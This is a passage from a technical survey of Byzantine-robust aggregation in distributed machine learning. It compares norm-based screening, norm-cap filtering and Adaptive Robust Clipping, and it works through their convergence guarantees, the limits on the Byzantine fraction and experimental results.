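Norm-based screening does not satisfy the inequality for any κ. Suppose that all the honest workers send the same nonzero vector g. The average squared distance within the honest group is zero, so the inequality requires R to equal g exactly, however large κ is. If the Byzantine workers send zeros, the server keeps all the zeros and discards only honest updates. With β = α, the output is

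R = ((m − 2f)/(m − f)) g,

which is too short. With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, it is 0.6g.

The property measures error relative to the disagreement among honest workers, but screening depends on how long each update is. Adding the same vector to every update leaves the disagreement unchanged but changes the lengths, which can change which updates the server discards. Clipping with a fixed threshold fails for a similar reason. Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule with the property loses it if the server first clips every update at such a threshold.

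Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours first does not repair screening either, although the same step brings several standard rules close to the best possible κ. Suppose that eight honest workers send g and two Byzantine workers send −3g, and that the server replaces each update with the average of the eight updates nearest to it, including itself. The honest updates stay at g. Each Byzantine update becomes the average of the two Byzantine updates and six honest ones, which is zero. The server then screens out two copies of g, keeps the two zeros, and returns 0.75g.

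### What the failure costs

The first cost is that ready-made convergence results do not apply. Allouah and colleagues give one for any (f, κ)-robust rule, for smooth losses that may be non-convex. With the heterogeneity constants G and B defined earlier, provided that κB² is below 1 and the step size η is at most 1/L, the average squared gradient norm over T rounds is at most

2D/((1 − κB²)ηT) + κG²/(1 − κB²),

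where D is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible honest loss. When κ is close to its minimum, the second term matches, up to a constant factor, the lowest error floor that any algorithm can guarantee. Screening has no finite κ to put into this formula, so it needs a separate analysis.

Byzantine workers can also slow training under screening, even when all the honest losses are identical. In that case G and B are zero and the formula reduces to 2D/(ηT), the same guarantee as with no Byzantine workers. But with screening, if a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and β = α, they can shorten every step by a quarter by sending zeros, or by half by sending reversed gradients. The server cannot safely compensate by doubling the step size from the usual 1/L to 2/L, because if the attackers behave honestly in a later round, the step can overshoot the minimum by as much as the model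 was away from it.

Under screening, no surviving update is longer than the longest honest one, so an attack can never make the model take a longer step than that honest update would have caused. (f, κ)-robustness does not guarantee this limit. Allouah and colleagues prove it for a clipping scheme whose threshold adapts to the updates, and show that the standard rules lack it without such clipping.

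### Why training can still converge

Screening can converge without a finite κ because, when honest workers agree, the error it allows is proportional to the gradient. If 2α/(1 − β) is below 1, R has a positive component in the direction of the gradient.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, prove convergence from two conditions that do not mention κ:

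- ⟨E[R], ∇F⟩ ≥ (1 − sin γ)‖∇F‖², for some angle γ between 0 and 90 degrees
- E‖R‖² ≤ c₁‖∇F‖² + c₂, for some constants c₁ and c₂

Here E is the average over the random sampling of data, and ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the angle between two vectors is less than 90°. The first condition keeps the output aligned with the true gradient, and the second limits its length. Together they guarantee convergence up to an error floor proportional to c₂ for smooth losses, including non-convex ones, if the step size is small enough. The result also covers rules without a finite κ, such as centered clipping, if they meet both conditions.

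Xu and colleagues do not analyse norm-based screening, but when all the honest workers send the true gradient, both conditions follow from the bound of Zhou and colleagues. The error is at most 2α/(1 − β) times the length of the gradient, so the first condition holds with sin γ = 2α/(1 − β). R is no longer than the gradient, so the second holds with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. The error floor is then zero. Requiring sin γ to be below 1 again gives the one-third limit.

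When honest workers disagree, the same calculation guarantees alignment only while

‖∇F‖ > Δ / (1 − 2α/(1 − β)).

With β = α, the right-hand side is 2Δ when 20% of the workers are Byzantine and 7Δ when 30% are. If the gradient norm is below this value, the bound no longer rules out an attack that stalls or reverses the step, even though the Byzantine fraction is below one third.

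## What convergence is guaranteed

The error bound covers a single round, but convergence depends on how the errors add up over many rounds. Four sets of theorems address this under different assumptions. Their limits on the Byzantine fraction range from one third down to a few percent, and only one set guarantees that training reaches the exact minimum.

### Honest workers that share a minimum

Gupta and Vaidya assume that all the honest losses share a minimum θ*. The honest workers together must have enough data to determine θ*, but a single worker need not. In their six-worker test problem, a line of parameter vectors fits any one worker's data perfectly. Formally, the average loss of any m − f honest workers must be strongly convex with constant λ, and each honest worker's loss must be smooth with constant L.

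Suppose that the current parameters are at distance r from θ*. The next step brings them closer if the sum of the surviving updates pulls toward θ*:

1. The gradients of m − f honest workers would together pull with a strength of at least (m − f)λr.
2. The server may discard f of these gradients. Each is at most Lr long, so the pull falls by at most fLr.
3. Up to f Byzantine updates survive. None is longer than the longest honest one, so together they push the other way with a strength of at most fLr.

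The remaining pull is positive if (m − f)λ > 2fL, which rearranges to

α < 1/(1 + 2L/λ).

Under this condition, the parameters converge exactly to θ* if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/(t + 1).

The authors reach a second limit by assuming redundancy, meaning that any m − 2f honest workers hold enough data to determine θ*. The average loss of any such group is then strongly convex with some constant λ′. At least m − 2f honest updates always survive screening, since at most f of the m − f survivors are Byzantine. They pull with a strength of at least (m − 2f)λ′r against a push of at most fLr, so training converges if

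α < 1/(2 + L/λ′).

Any algorithm that recovers θ* exactly needs redundant data, for the same reason that no rule works when half the workers are Byzantine. If the data of m − 2f workers fit two parameter vectors equally well, and the remaining two groups of f workers each support a different one, the server cannot tell which group is Byzantine. The ratio L/λ′ in the limit, however, comes from the screening method.

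In the test problem with six workers, L is 1, λ is about 0.356 and λ′ is about 0.258. The condition on λ allows a Byzantine fraction of 15.1%, and the condition on λ′, the redundancy condition, allows 17.0%. One Byzantine worker in six is 16.7%, so only the redundancy condition covers the experiment. Whenever the condition on λ holds, the redundancy condition holds too.

With redundancy and a suitable constant step size, convergence is linear, which means that the distance to θ* shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round:

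‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ √(1 − q²) ‖θₜ − θ*‖, where q = (λ′ − α(2λ′ + L)) / ((1 − α)L).

The guaranteed speed falls to zero as α approaches the limit. In the test problem, q is only about 0.007, so the theorem guarantees that the error halves about every 32,000 rounds. The actual run used much larger steps that shrank over time, and it converged within the 50 rounds plotted. The guarantee is therefore far more useful for deciding whether training converges than for predicting how long it takes.

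Gupta and Vaidya also cover inexact gradients. If every honest gradient may be wrong by a vector of length up to τ, the parameters eventually stay within

(τ/λ′) · (1 − 2α) / (1 − α(2 + L/λ′))

of θ*. Without Byzantine workers this is τ/λ′. With one Byzantine worker in the six-worker problem it is 31 times as large, again because α is so close to the limit. The errors need not be random or cancel out, so the result also applies when the honest workers' minima differ slightly.

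### Independent data from one distribution

Ghosh and colleagues drop the assumptions of a shared minimum and convexity. They assume instead that all mn data points are drawn independently from one distribution, and that each entry of a data point's gradient is sub-exponential, meaning the probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially with its size. Here F is the population loss, the expected loss on a fresh data point, so the guarantee covers performance on new data as well as on the training set.

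For uncompressed gradients, with β a constant multiple of α, the smallest squared gradient norm over T rounds is, with high probability, at most

C₁L(F(θ₀) − F*)/T + C₂d²(α²/n + 1/(mn)),

where F* is the lowest possible loss, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term fades as training goes on, at the same 1/T rate as ordinary gradient descent on a non-convex loss. The second is the error floor. Its 1/(mn) part is the ordinary sampling error from having only mn data points, and its α²/n part is the price of the Byzantine workers.

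In their experiment with handwritten digits, 200 workers held 300 images each. With 10% of the workers Byzantine, α²/n is 0.000033 and 1/(mn) is 0.000017, so the Byzantine term is twice the sampling term. The two are equal when α² = 1/m, or f = √m. With 200 workers, the Byzantine term is therefore the larger one when 15 or more workers are Byzantine, however much data each worker has. Beyond that point, adding workers at the same α lowers only the sampling term, so the floor barely drops, while adding data to each worker lowers both terms.

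No algorithm can do much better in α, n and m. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved this for a simple task, estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution from data spread over m workers. Any algorithm has a constant probability of a squared error of order

α²/n + d/(mn)

or more. The α²/n term arises because each worker's average varies by about 1/√n. If the true mean moved by α/√n, only about a fraction α of the workers' messages would look different, and the Byzantine workers can fake that much.

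### The cost of many parameters

Ghosh and colleagues call their rate optimal because, for a fixed number of parameters d, their error floor matches this lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. The gap between the two widens as d grows, since the floor has a factor of d² on both terms, while the lower bound has a factor of d on the sampling term only.

The d² comes from squaring the bound on Δ, which is of order d/√n. One factor of √d is the usual one for a d-dimensional vector, since an error of about 1/√n in each entry gives a total error of about √(d/n). The other √d comes from requiring the bound to hold at every θ at once. Workers reuse the same data in every round, so the parameters that training visits depend on the data, and a bound for a single θ chosen in advance would not apply to them. The proof therefore covers the parameter space with a fine grid and allows for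 a large error at any grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d.

Their digit classifier had about 794,000 weights. With the numbers above, the floor is d² × 0.00005, or about 40d, before constants and logarithms. If each entry of a data point's gradient varies by about 1, the gradient from one image has a squared error of about d, so the guaranteed floor is about 40 times larger than that error. Once d passes about 20,000, which is small for a neural network, the floor exceeds the error from one image and the bound becomes uninformative. The lower bound for the same numbers is about d/60,000, more than two million times smaller than the floor.

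Better proofs could remove part of this gap but not all of it. Near the minimum, honest gradients consist mostly of noise with a length of about √(d/n). In high dimensions these lengths are nearly equal, so all the Byzantine workers can send one and the same vector that is just short enough to survive. The honest noise largely cancels in the average, while the Byzantine vectors add up. With β = α, training stalls where (1 − 2α)‖∇F‖ is about α√(d/n), which leaves a squared gradient norm of about

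α²d / ((1 − 2α)²n).

The guarantees for norm-based screening therefore have at least one factor of d in the Byzantine term, while the lower bound has none. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the dependence on d in their bound to the use of norms to remove Byzantine workers, and they leave improving it as an open problem.

Error bounds for rules that work entry by entry also grow with the dimension d. Yin and colleagues analysed the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each entry and averages the rest, and their bound on its squared error also has a factor of d² on both terms. For the coordinate-wise median, their bound in a linear regression example has a single factor of d on the Byzantine term, plus an extra term of order d/n².

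### Fresh random samples in every round

Gupta and colleagues analysed screening with β = α when workers compute their gradients from small random batches. They assume that each honest worker draws fresh data from a common distribution in every round, that its gradient is unbiased with variance at most σ², and that the loss is L-smooth and λ-strongly convex.

Their theorem requires α < λ/(2λ + L). This is the redundancy limit of Gupta and Vaidya with λ′ = λ, because any group of workers that samples from the same distribution has the same expected loss. For a small enough constant step size η, applied to the sum of the survivors,

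E‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + M²/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is a number below 1 that depends on η, α, L, λ and m, and

M² = (α²(1 + √(m − f − 1))² + η²(m − f)²) σ².

The initial error shrinks at a linear rate, leaving an error floor proportional to the variance σ². Averaging over a batch of k data points divides the variance by k, so larger batches lower the floor. In experiments with batches of 32 to 256 images, larger batches also made training more tolerant of Byzantine workers.

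But the constant in front of σ² is large. With 40 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and L = λ = 1, the best step size gives a floor of about 18σ². On such a loss, one honest worker alone could take a single step of size 1 and end up at an expected squared distance of at most σ² from the minimizer.

The theorem assumes nothing about the noise except its variance. Byzantine updates that survive screening can be as long as the longest honest one, and with heavy-tailed noise the expected length of the longest of m − f honest gradients can exceed the true gradient's length by about σ√(m − f). The guaranteed error floor therefore rises in proportion to the number of workers when α stays fixed, even though more workers would lower the error of a plain average of honest gradients.

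The first term of M² also does not contain η, while 1 − ρ shrinks with η, so the floor in the formula eventually rises as the step size decreases. Smaller steps usually reduce the effect of noise, and the rise here is a side effect of one loose inequality in the proof.

The proof also wrongly assumes that the honest gradients that survive screening are still correct on average, when screening favours short ones. Suppose ten honest workers estimate a gradient whose true value is 1, and each gets 0 with probability 90% and 10 with probability 10%. If the server discards the longest update, the expected average of the other nine is about 0.39, even though every worker is honest.

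A small change to the argument closes the gap. The noise of all the honest gradients together averages to zero, so the noise of the survivors can be biased only by as much as the noise of the discarded ones, and there are at most f of those. Their expected pull is at most fσ√(m − f). The limit on α stays the same, and the noise term roughly doubles. With this change and a tighter inequality in place of the loose one, the floor on the expected squared distance for small steps becomes

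(ασ(1 + √(m − f − 1) + √(m − f)) / (λ − α(2λ + L)))².

In the example with 40 workers this is about 37σ², twice the published figure, but smaller steps no longer make it worse.

### Any smooth loss, with a limit on disagreement

Zhou and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex, convex and strongly convex losses. They need only a smooth loss and their constant cap on Δ, with no assumption about the distribution of the data. Most of the proof effort goes into establishing one inequality.

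Write C = 2α/(1 − β) for the coefficient in the error bound, and take a step of size 1/L:

1. Smoothness limits how much the loss can change in a step: F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) − (1/L)⟨∇F, R⟩ + (1/2L)‖R‖².
2. Completing the square gives the one-round inequality stated earlier, F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) − (1/2L)(‖∇F‖² − ‖R − ∇F‖²).
3. The error is at most C‖∇F‖ + Δ. The square of this sum is at most C‖∇F‖² + Δ²/(1 − C).
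4. Substituting this gives F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) − ((1 − C)/2L)‖∇F‖² + Δ²/(2L(1 − C)).

The loss cannot fall by more than F(θ₀) − F* in total. Adding up the last inequality over T rounds therefore limits how large the gradients can have been:

average of ‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2L(F(θ₀) − F*)/((1 − C)T) + Δ²/(1 − C)².

The published theorem leaves the split in step 3 as a free parameter, and the split used here gives the lowest floor. The result needs only C < 1, which is again the one-third limit. Byzantine workers multiply the number of rounds needed and the floor by the following factors, relative to C = 0.

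| Byzantine fraction α (β = α) | Rounds needed | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.3 | 1.7Δ² |
| 20% | × 2 | 4Δ² |
| 30% | × 7 | 49Δ² |

This floor is too pessimistic when there are few Byzantine workers, because the error bound includes the full Δ however few there are. At α = β = 10%, the tighter error bound of Ghosh and colleagues lowers the floor from 1.7Δ² to about 0.08Δ², if the average of all the honest gradients is close to the true gradient.

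For convex losses, Zhou and colleagues bound the loss after the last round instead of an average over rounds. The gap F(θ_T) − F* falls as 1/T to a floor roughly proportional to Δ times the distance from the minimum. They have to assume that the parameters stay within a fixed multiple of their starting distance from θ*. This depends on the run itself, so nobody can check it in advance when Byzantine workers influence every step.

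For strongly convex losses they use a step size of 2/(L + λ) and follow the distance to θ*:

‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ ((2LC + L − λ)/(L + λ))ᵀ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + Δ/(λ − LC).

The rate is linear, but the bracket is below 1 only if C < λ/L. With β = α, this means α < 1/(1 + 2L/λ), the formula Gupta and Vaidya also obtained.

### Why the limits on the Byzantine fraction differ

The table shows the largest Byzantine fraction each theorem covers when β = α, for L/λ (or L/λ′) equal to 1 and 10.

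| Theorem | Limit on α | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Vaidya, any m − f honest workers determine θ* | 1/(1 + 2L/λ) | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| Gupta and Vaidya, any m − 2f do | 1/(2 + L/λ′) | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Gupta and colleagues, noisy gradients | 1/(2 + L/λ) | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, strongly convex | 1/(1 + 2L/λ) | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, non-convex or convex | 1/3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
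| Ghosh and colleagues, uncompressed | about 0.293 | 29.3% | 29.3% |

Zhou and colleagues' guarantees allow 33 Byzantine workers in 100 on an arbitrary smooth loss but only 4 on a strongly convex loss with condition number 10. The limits differ because their strongly convex theorem tracks the distance to the minimum, while their other two theorems track the loss, and one can decrease while the other increases.

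Ten workers, three of them Byzantine, train on the loss F = ½(10x² + y²), which has condition number 10, with the parameters at (1, 3.16). The honest workers all send the true gradient, (10, 3.16). The Byzantine workers send vectors of almost the same length that push the parameters directly away from the minimum when the server subtracts them. The server discards three honest updates and averages the other seven. After a step of size 1/L = 0.1, the parameters are at about (0.56, 3.41). Their distance from the minimum has grown from 3.32 to 3.46, but the loss has dropped from 10 to 7.4. The attack slows the descent along the steep x direction and reverses it along the flat y direction, where moving the wrong way raises the loss only a little.

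Tracking the loss removes the condition number from the limit on α. Strong convexity implies ‖∇F‖² ≥ 2λ(F − F*). Combined with step 4, this shows that the gap F − F* shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − (1 − C)λ/L in every round, down to a floor of Δ²/(2λ(1 − C)²). Convergence is then linear for any α below one third. Zhou and colleagues note only that their non-convex guarantee still applies up to that limit. A badly conditioned loss requires more rounds, but it does not reduce the number of Byzantine workers that screening can tolerate when Δ stays bounded. The same argument works for random batches, because step 4 holds whatever the noise in a given round, and Δ² is at most (m − f)σ² in expectation. The argument needs no claim about which honest gradients survive, though its floor can be higher than that of Gupta and colleagues.

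Gupta and Vaidya's limits depend on a different ratio. Their L comes from the loss of the steepest honest worker, and their λ comes from the average loss of a group of workers. If a few workers hold most of the information about some parameter, L/λ can be large even when the overall loss has condition number 1.

Suppose that 100 workers train a spam filter, and that only three honest workers have emails containing a certain rare word. Their gradients for that word's weight are Lr, where r is the distance from the correct weight, and the other 95 honest workers' gradients are zero. Two Byzantine workers send −Lr, shortened slightly. If we consider this parameter alone, the server discards two of the three nonzero honest gradients because they are the longest. The remaining gradients add up to about Lr − 2Lr = −Lr, so the weight moves away from its correct value in every round.

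Redundancy holds here, since any 96 honest workers include at least one who has seen the word, and a method that compared workers' updates could use the answer on which the three workers agree. But the redundancy limit is 1/(2 + 96), or about 1%, and 2% of the workers are Byzantine, so the theorem rightly gives no guarantee. In examples of this form the limit is exact, meaning that screening converges against every attack only if more than f informative honest updates remain after the server discards f. With two Byzantine workers, at least five workers must have seen the word.

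## Clipping the largest updates instead of discarding them

Screening is weakest when Byzantine updates are short, because the server then discards honest ones. The 2019 manuscript by Gupta and Vaidya also describes norm-cap filtering, which shortens the longest updates instead of discarding them. The server sorts the updates by norm, scales the f longest down to the length c of the (f + 1)th longest without changing their directions, and sums or averages all m updates. A survey, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), describes the rule under its later name, comparative gradient clipping (CGC), which is easy to confuse with CGE, the rule that discards the longest updates.

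The f + 1 longest updates include at least one honest update, so the cap c never exceeds the length of the longest honest update. Clipped Byzantine updates therefore have the same length limit as Byzantine updates that survive screening.

### More honest weight in the average

Suppose that all the honest workers send the same gradient g and that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. The cap then equals the length of g exactly, whatever the attackers send, and the server shortens no honest update. The honest workers contribute (1 − α)g to the average. The most damaging thing the attackers can contribute is −αg, which gives

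R = (1 − 2α)g.

With clipping, the model moves in the right direction for every α below one half, the highest limit any rule can have. The limit is one third under screening because the server discards honest updates, which raises the attackers' share of those that remain.

The seven-update example shows what this costs and what it gains. The correct answer is (1, 0).

| Both Byzantine workers send | Plain average | Screening | Norm-cap filtering | All updates scaled to one length |
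|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 0) | (−2.14, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.37, 0) | (0.50, 0) |
| (−0.9, 0) | (0.46, 0) | (0.2, −0.04) | (0.43, 0) | (0.42, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) | (0.56, −0.04) | (0.68, 0) | (0.70, 0) |

Capping more than doubles the progress under the quiet attack in the second row. It does much worse than screening under the loud attack in the first row, because the server keeps two bad updates that screening would have removed. The loud attack is also the worst one possible against capping on these numbers, with an error of 0.63, compared with 0.85 for the worst attack on screening.

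An attacker needs less information to exploit norm-cap filtering than screening. To get the longest possible update past screening, Byzantine workers must estimate the lengths of the honest updates. Under norm-cap filtering, they can send any very long vector, and the server shortens it to the maximum allowed length.

### The condition for convergence

Gupta and Vaidya analyse capping for convex losses under the redundancy assumption they used for screening, with λ′ again the strong convexity constant for any m − 2f honest workers. They state that the parameters converge to the shared minimum θ* if

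α < 1/(2 + L/λ′ − λ′/L).

When L = λ′, this limit is one half. As L/λ′ grows, the gain over screening's limit of 1/(2 + L/λ′) shrinks quickly. In the test problem with six workers, clipping raises the limit only from 17.0% to 17.8%.

The manuscript gives no proof but promises one in a revision. *Echo-CGC* (Zhang and Tseng, 2020) cites a proof for exact gradients in a 2020 conference paper by Gupta and Vaidya, and extends the result to gradients from random batches when all workers sample from the same data. The extension requires the noise variance to shrink in proportion to the squared gradient, and so disappear at the minimum, which is a strong assumption.

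A short argument proves the stated condition and a better one. Let r be the distance from the parameters to θ*, and let s = c/(Lr). Every honest gradient has norm at most Lr, so s is at most 1.

1. Every honest gradient pulls toward θ* or is neutral, because the losses are convex and share their minimum.
2. An honest update that the server shortens keeps at least the fraction s of its pull, since its length falls from at most Lr to c. An update that the server leaves alone keeps all of it.
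3. The honest workers therefore keep at least s times their full pull, which is s(m − f)λr or more. Here λ is the strong convexity constant of the average honest loss.
4. The server shortens at most f updates, so at least m − 2f honest ones are untouched. They add a further (1 − s)(m − 2f)λ′r.
5. The Byzantine updates push the other way with a strength of at most fc = s·fLr.

The total pull is positive whenever (m − f)λ > fL, that is, when

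α < 1/(1 + L/λ).

This limit is never below the stated one, because λ and L are both at least λ′. The table compares the limits when λ and λ′ are equal.

| Rule | Limit on α | L/λ = 1 | L/λ = 2 | L/λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1/(2 + L/λ′) | 33.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| Capping, as stated in 2019 | 1/(2 + L/λ′ − λ′/L) | 50.0% | 28.6% | 8.4% |
| Capping, from the argument above | 1/(1 + L/λ) | 50.0% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

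The difference between λ and λ′ matters most when a few workers hold most of the information about a parameter. In the spam filter example, screening discarded two of the three honest updates that carried information about a rare word. Capping keeps all three, so they outweigh the two reversed Byzantine updates by 3Lr to 2Lr, and the word's weight moves in the right direction. The new condition holds in this example because (m − f)λ = 3L > 2L, while the stated condition allows only about 1% Byzantine workers.

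No method could guarantee exact recovery with one fewer informed worker. If only two of the 98 honest workers had data on the word, some groups of 96 would have none, and the data would no longer be redundant. Gupta and Vaidya (2020) proved in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that redundancy is both necessary and sufficient for exact recovery.

Capping also works without a shared minimum. If every honest update is within Δ of a reference vector S, then

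‖R − S‖ ≤ 2α‖S‖ + 2Δ.

After clipping, a Byzantine update has length at most ‖S‖ + Δ, so it is at most 2‖S‖ + Δ from S. Clipping moves each vector to the nearest point in the ball of radius c, which never increases the distance between two vectors, so every clipped honest update is within Δ of the clipped S. Because c is at least the length of the shortest honest update, clipping moves S by at most Δ, and every clipped honest update is therefore within 2Δ of the original S. Averaging these distances gives the bound.

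In the convergence argument for smooth losses, the coefficient 2α replaces 2α/(1 − β). Training on a non-convex loss therefore converges to an error floor for any α below one half, provided that Δ stays bounded. With 30% of the workers Byzantine, the guarantee requires 2.5 times as many rounds as with none, compared with 7 times under screening. Capping also has a lower guaranteed floor than screening at 30%, but a higher one at 20% because its bound contains 2Δ instead of Δ.

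### Whether discarding is better

Ghosh and colleagues argue in a footnote that discarding works better than clipping for both small and large α. When α is close to zero, their algorithm discards almost nothing, while clipping may shrink honest gradients and slow training. When α is large, their algorithm removes the Byzantine updates, while clipping only shortens them.

The first argument applies only to a threshold chosen without regard to α. Norm-cap filtering shortens no updates when f = 0, and when f > 0 it distorts honest updates less than discarding does. In the earlier example, ten honest workers each report 10 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 1. Discarding the longest update gives 0.39 on average, while capping it at the length of the next longest gives 0.61.

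The second argument holds if the Byzantine updates are long. With identical honest gradients, screening then returns g exactly, and capping returns (1 − 2α)g. But attackers can send short updates instead, in which case screening returns (1 − 3α)/(1 − α) times g and capping still returns (1 − 2α)g. Screening works better against hardware faults and careless attackers, but capping has the better worst case when the honest workers agree.

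Capping has a weakness that the footnote omits. A single unusually long honest update raises the cap for every Byzantine worker. Suppose that 79 honest workers send 1, one honest worker sends 50 and 20 Byzantine workers send −1,000. Norm-cap filtering shrinks the Byzantine updates to −50 and returns about −8.7. Under screening, the outlier lets at most one long Byzantine update stay in the average. Even if that update is just short of −50, the average is about 0.36, which has the right sign.

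Clipping more than f updates is a simple remedy. If the server shortens the 32 longest updates in this example instead of the 20 longest, the cap falls to 1, and the average is 0.6.

### Scaling every update to the same length

Gupta and Vaidya also informally sketch a variant that normalises updates instead of capping only the largest. The server scales every nonzero update to the norm of the (m − f)th shortest. Short honest updates grow, and Byzantine updates still cannot exceed that norm. Gupta and Vaidya expect the variant to converge whenever capping does, and perhaps with a larger Byzantine fraction.

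The argument for capping supports the first expectation. Clipping an honest gradient of length at most Lr to length c leaves at least the fraction c/(Lr) of its pull toward the minimizer, so the condition (m − f)λ > fL is again enough. The argument does not show that clipping tolerates more Byzantine workers than this condition allows.

Normalisation can move training away from the minimum of the average loss when honest workers have different minima, even with no attackers. For example, if three workers have the losses ½θ², ½θ² and ½(θ − 3)², their average loss is lowest at θ = 1, where the gradients are 1, 1 and −2. Scaled to equal length, the gradients become 1, 1 and −1, which do not cancel, so training moves on to θ = 0, the median of the three minima. Norm-cap filtering with f = 0 leaves the gradients unchanged, so training stops at θ = 1.

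The Covenant-72B run used a practical method related to this scheme, clipping all updates relative to their median norm.

### Clipping at a fixed threshold

The simplest form of clipping uses a constant c that the operator chooses before training. The server replaces each update g with

clip(g) = min(1, c/‖g‖) · g,

and usually passes the results to a robust aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues point out that several earlier experiments on robust rules relied on this step without explaining why it helped.

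Clipping updates to a fixed maximum length c before applying a robust rule destroys (f, κ)-robustness, which requires the squared error to be at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. Suppose all m − f honest workers send the same vector x, of length 2c. The variance is zero, so the output must be exactly x. But clipping halves every honest update, so the robust rule receives m − f copies of x/2 and must return x/2. The squared error is then c² while the variance is zero, so no value of κ satisfies the requirement.

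In that example the server still steps in the right direction, but only half as far. Clipping can do more damage when honest workers' gradients differ. Suppose three honest gradients are 3, −1 and −1, with an average of 1/3. Clipping them at 1 changes the average to −1/3, so the model moves in the wrong direction even without an attack. Norm-cap filtering with f = 1 causes the same error here. If one worker may be Byzantine, there is no way to tell whether the 3 is honest. But a fixed threshold causes the error even when f is set to 0.

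### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Allouah and colleagues designed Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC) to keep the benefit of clipping without losing the robustness property. The server shortens the

k = ⌊2(f/m)(m − f)⌋

longest updates to the length of the next longest, where ⌊·⌋ rounds down. It then applies another robust rule to the result instead of averaging. With 15 workers, k is 4 when f = 3 and 5 when f = 4. The extra cost is O(md + m log m), the same as for screening.

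The number k is always at least f, so the cap never exceeds the longest honest update. Because k is also always below m − f, at least one honest update stays unclipped, which the proof relies on. When the honest updates are identical, the cap is therefore at least as long as they are, and the server changes none of them. More generally, clipping can shift the honest average only to the extent that honest lengths differ, which the variance of the honest updates already measures.

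If the server clips q honest updates and leaves u of them alone, the robustness coefficient rises by at most q/u. Since q is at most k, the choice of k gives

κ_new ≤ κ + 2f/(m − 2f).

No rule can have κ below f/(m − 2f), so capping at most triples the coefficient. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the added term is 2/3. The robust rule after capping is necessary. If the honest workers all send g and the others send −g, capping followed by a plain average returns (1 − 2α)g rather than g, so, like screening, it has no finite κ.

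### Measurements of ARC

ARC weakens the theoretical guarantee, but it helped a great deal in the experiments. Allouah and colleagues first trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 15 workers, 3 or 4 of them Byzantine. They mixed each update with its nearest neighbours, aggregated the results with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, and compared ARC with fixed clipping thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. They measured the highest accuracy reached during training under each of five attacks and used the lowest of the five as the score.

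No fixed threshold worked in every configuration. A threshold of 2 was best when the workers' data differed strongly, but 20 was much better when the data differed extremely. The threshold of 2 worked against workers that reversed their gradients but failed against workers that trained on flipped labels. When the data differed strongly, 2 was the best fixed threshold with three Byzantine workers, but its score fell below 50% with four. ARC matched or beat the best fixed threshold in every configuration without tuning.

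With ten honest workers and extremely different data, the unclipped rules reached only about 15% accuracy with a single Byzantine worker, little better than guessing among ten digits. With ARC, accuracy was above 85% with one or two Byzantine workers, and the trimmed mean reached about 70% with three. When the data differed only moderately, ARC made little difference with up to three Byzantine workers, but it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80% with seven Byzantine workers among 17.

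They also trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 17 workers, one of them Byzantine. The geometric median in the table is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Data | Robust rule | Accuracy without clipping | Accuracy with ARC | Plain averaging, no attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
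| Different | geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
| Very different | trimmed mean | 40.7% | 60.5% | 70% |
| Very different | geometric median | 16.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

The scores overstate how well each method would do in practice, because a server without clean test data cannot tell which round produced the best model. This bias applies to all the methods alike, so the large gaps between them are still informative. The experiments do not test norm-cap filtering or screening on their own, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from clipping alone.

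### Why a good starting point helps

With heterogeneous data, the lowest error that any algorithm can guarantee grows without limit as α approaches 1/(2 + B²). ARC avoids this growth under one extra assumption.

The proof of the floor uses two groups of workers whose loss minima are a distance z apart, where z can be arbitrarily large. Wherever training starts, at least one group has a gradient proportional to z. If the honest gradients at the starting point have norms of at most a known ζ, z is bounded too.

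ARC can use this because, unlike the standard robust rules, it never returns a vector longer than the longest honest update. Smoothness then limits the growth of the longest honest gradient to a factor of at most 1 + ηL in one step of size η, and so to at most e^(ηLT) over T rounds. Allouah and colleagues choose η so that ηT is at most D/(κG²), where D is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest honest loss. This keeps the gradients below a fixed limit ρ, however many rounds the training lasts.

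The formal result is weaker than this description suggests. The guarantee beats the general floor only when α is within a fraction 1/Ψ of the limit 1/(2 + B²), where

Ψ = 640(1 + 1/B²)²(1 + B²ρ²/G²).

For B² = 2 the limit is 25% and Ψ is at least 1,440, so the range of α in which ARC provably improves on the floor is less than 0.02 percentage points wide. A system would need nearly 6,000 workers for this range to be as wide as one worker's share of the system. The authors acknowledge that in small systems the range contains at most one value of f.

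The guaranteed error is also large. Substituting the floor into the theorem gives a bound of more than 150ρ² on the squared gradient norm. Since ρ is at least ζ, an untrained model would satisfy a better bound. The theorem shows that a bounded start stops the error from growing without limit near the breakpoint, but it cannot explain accuracies of 85%.

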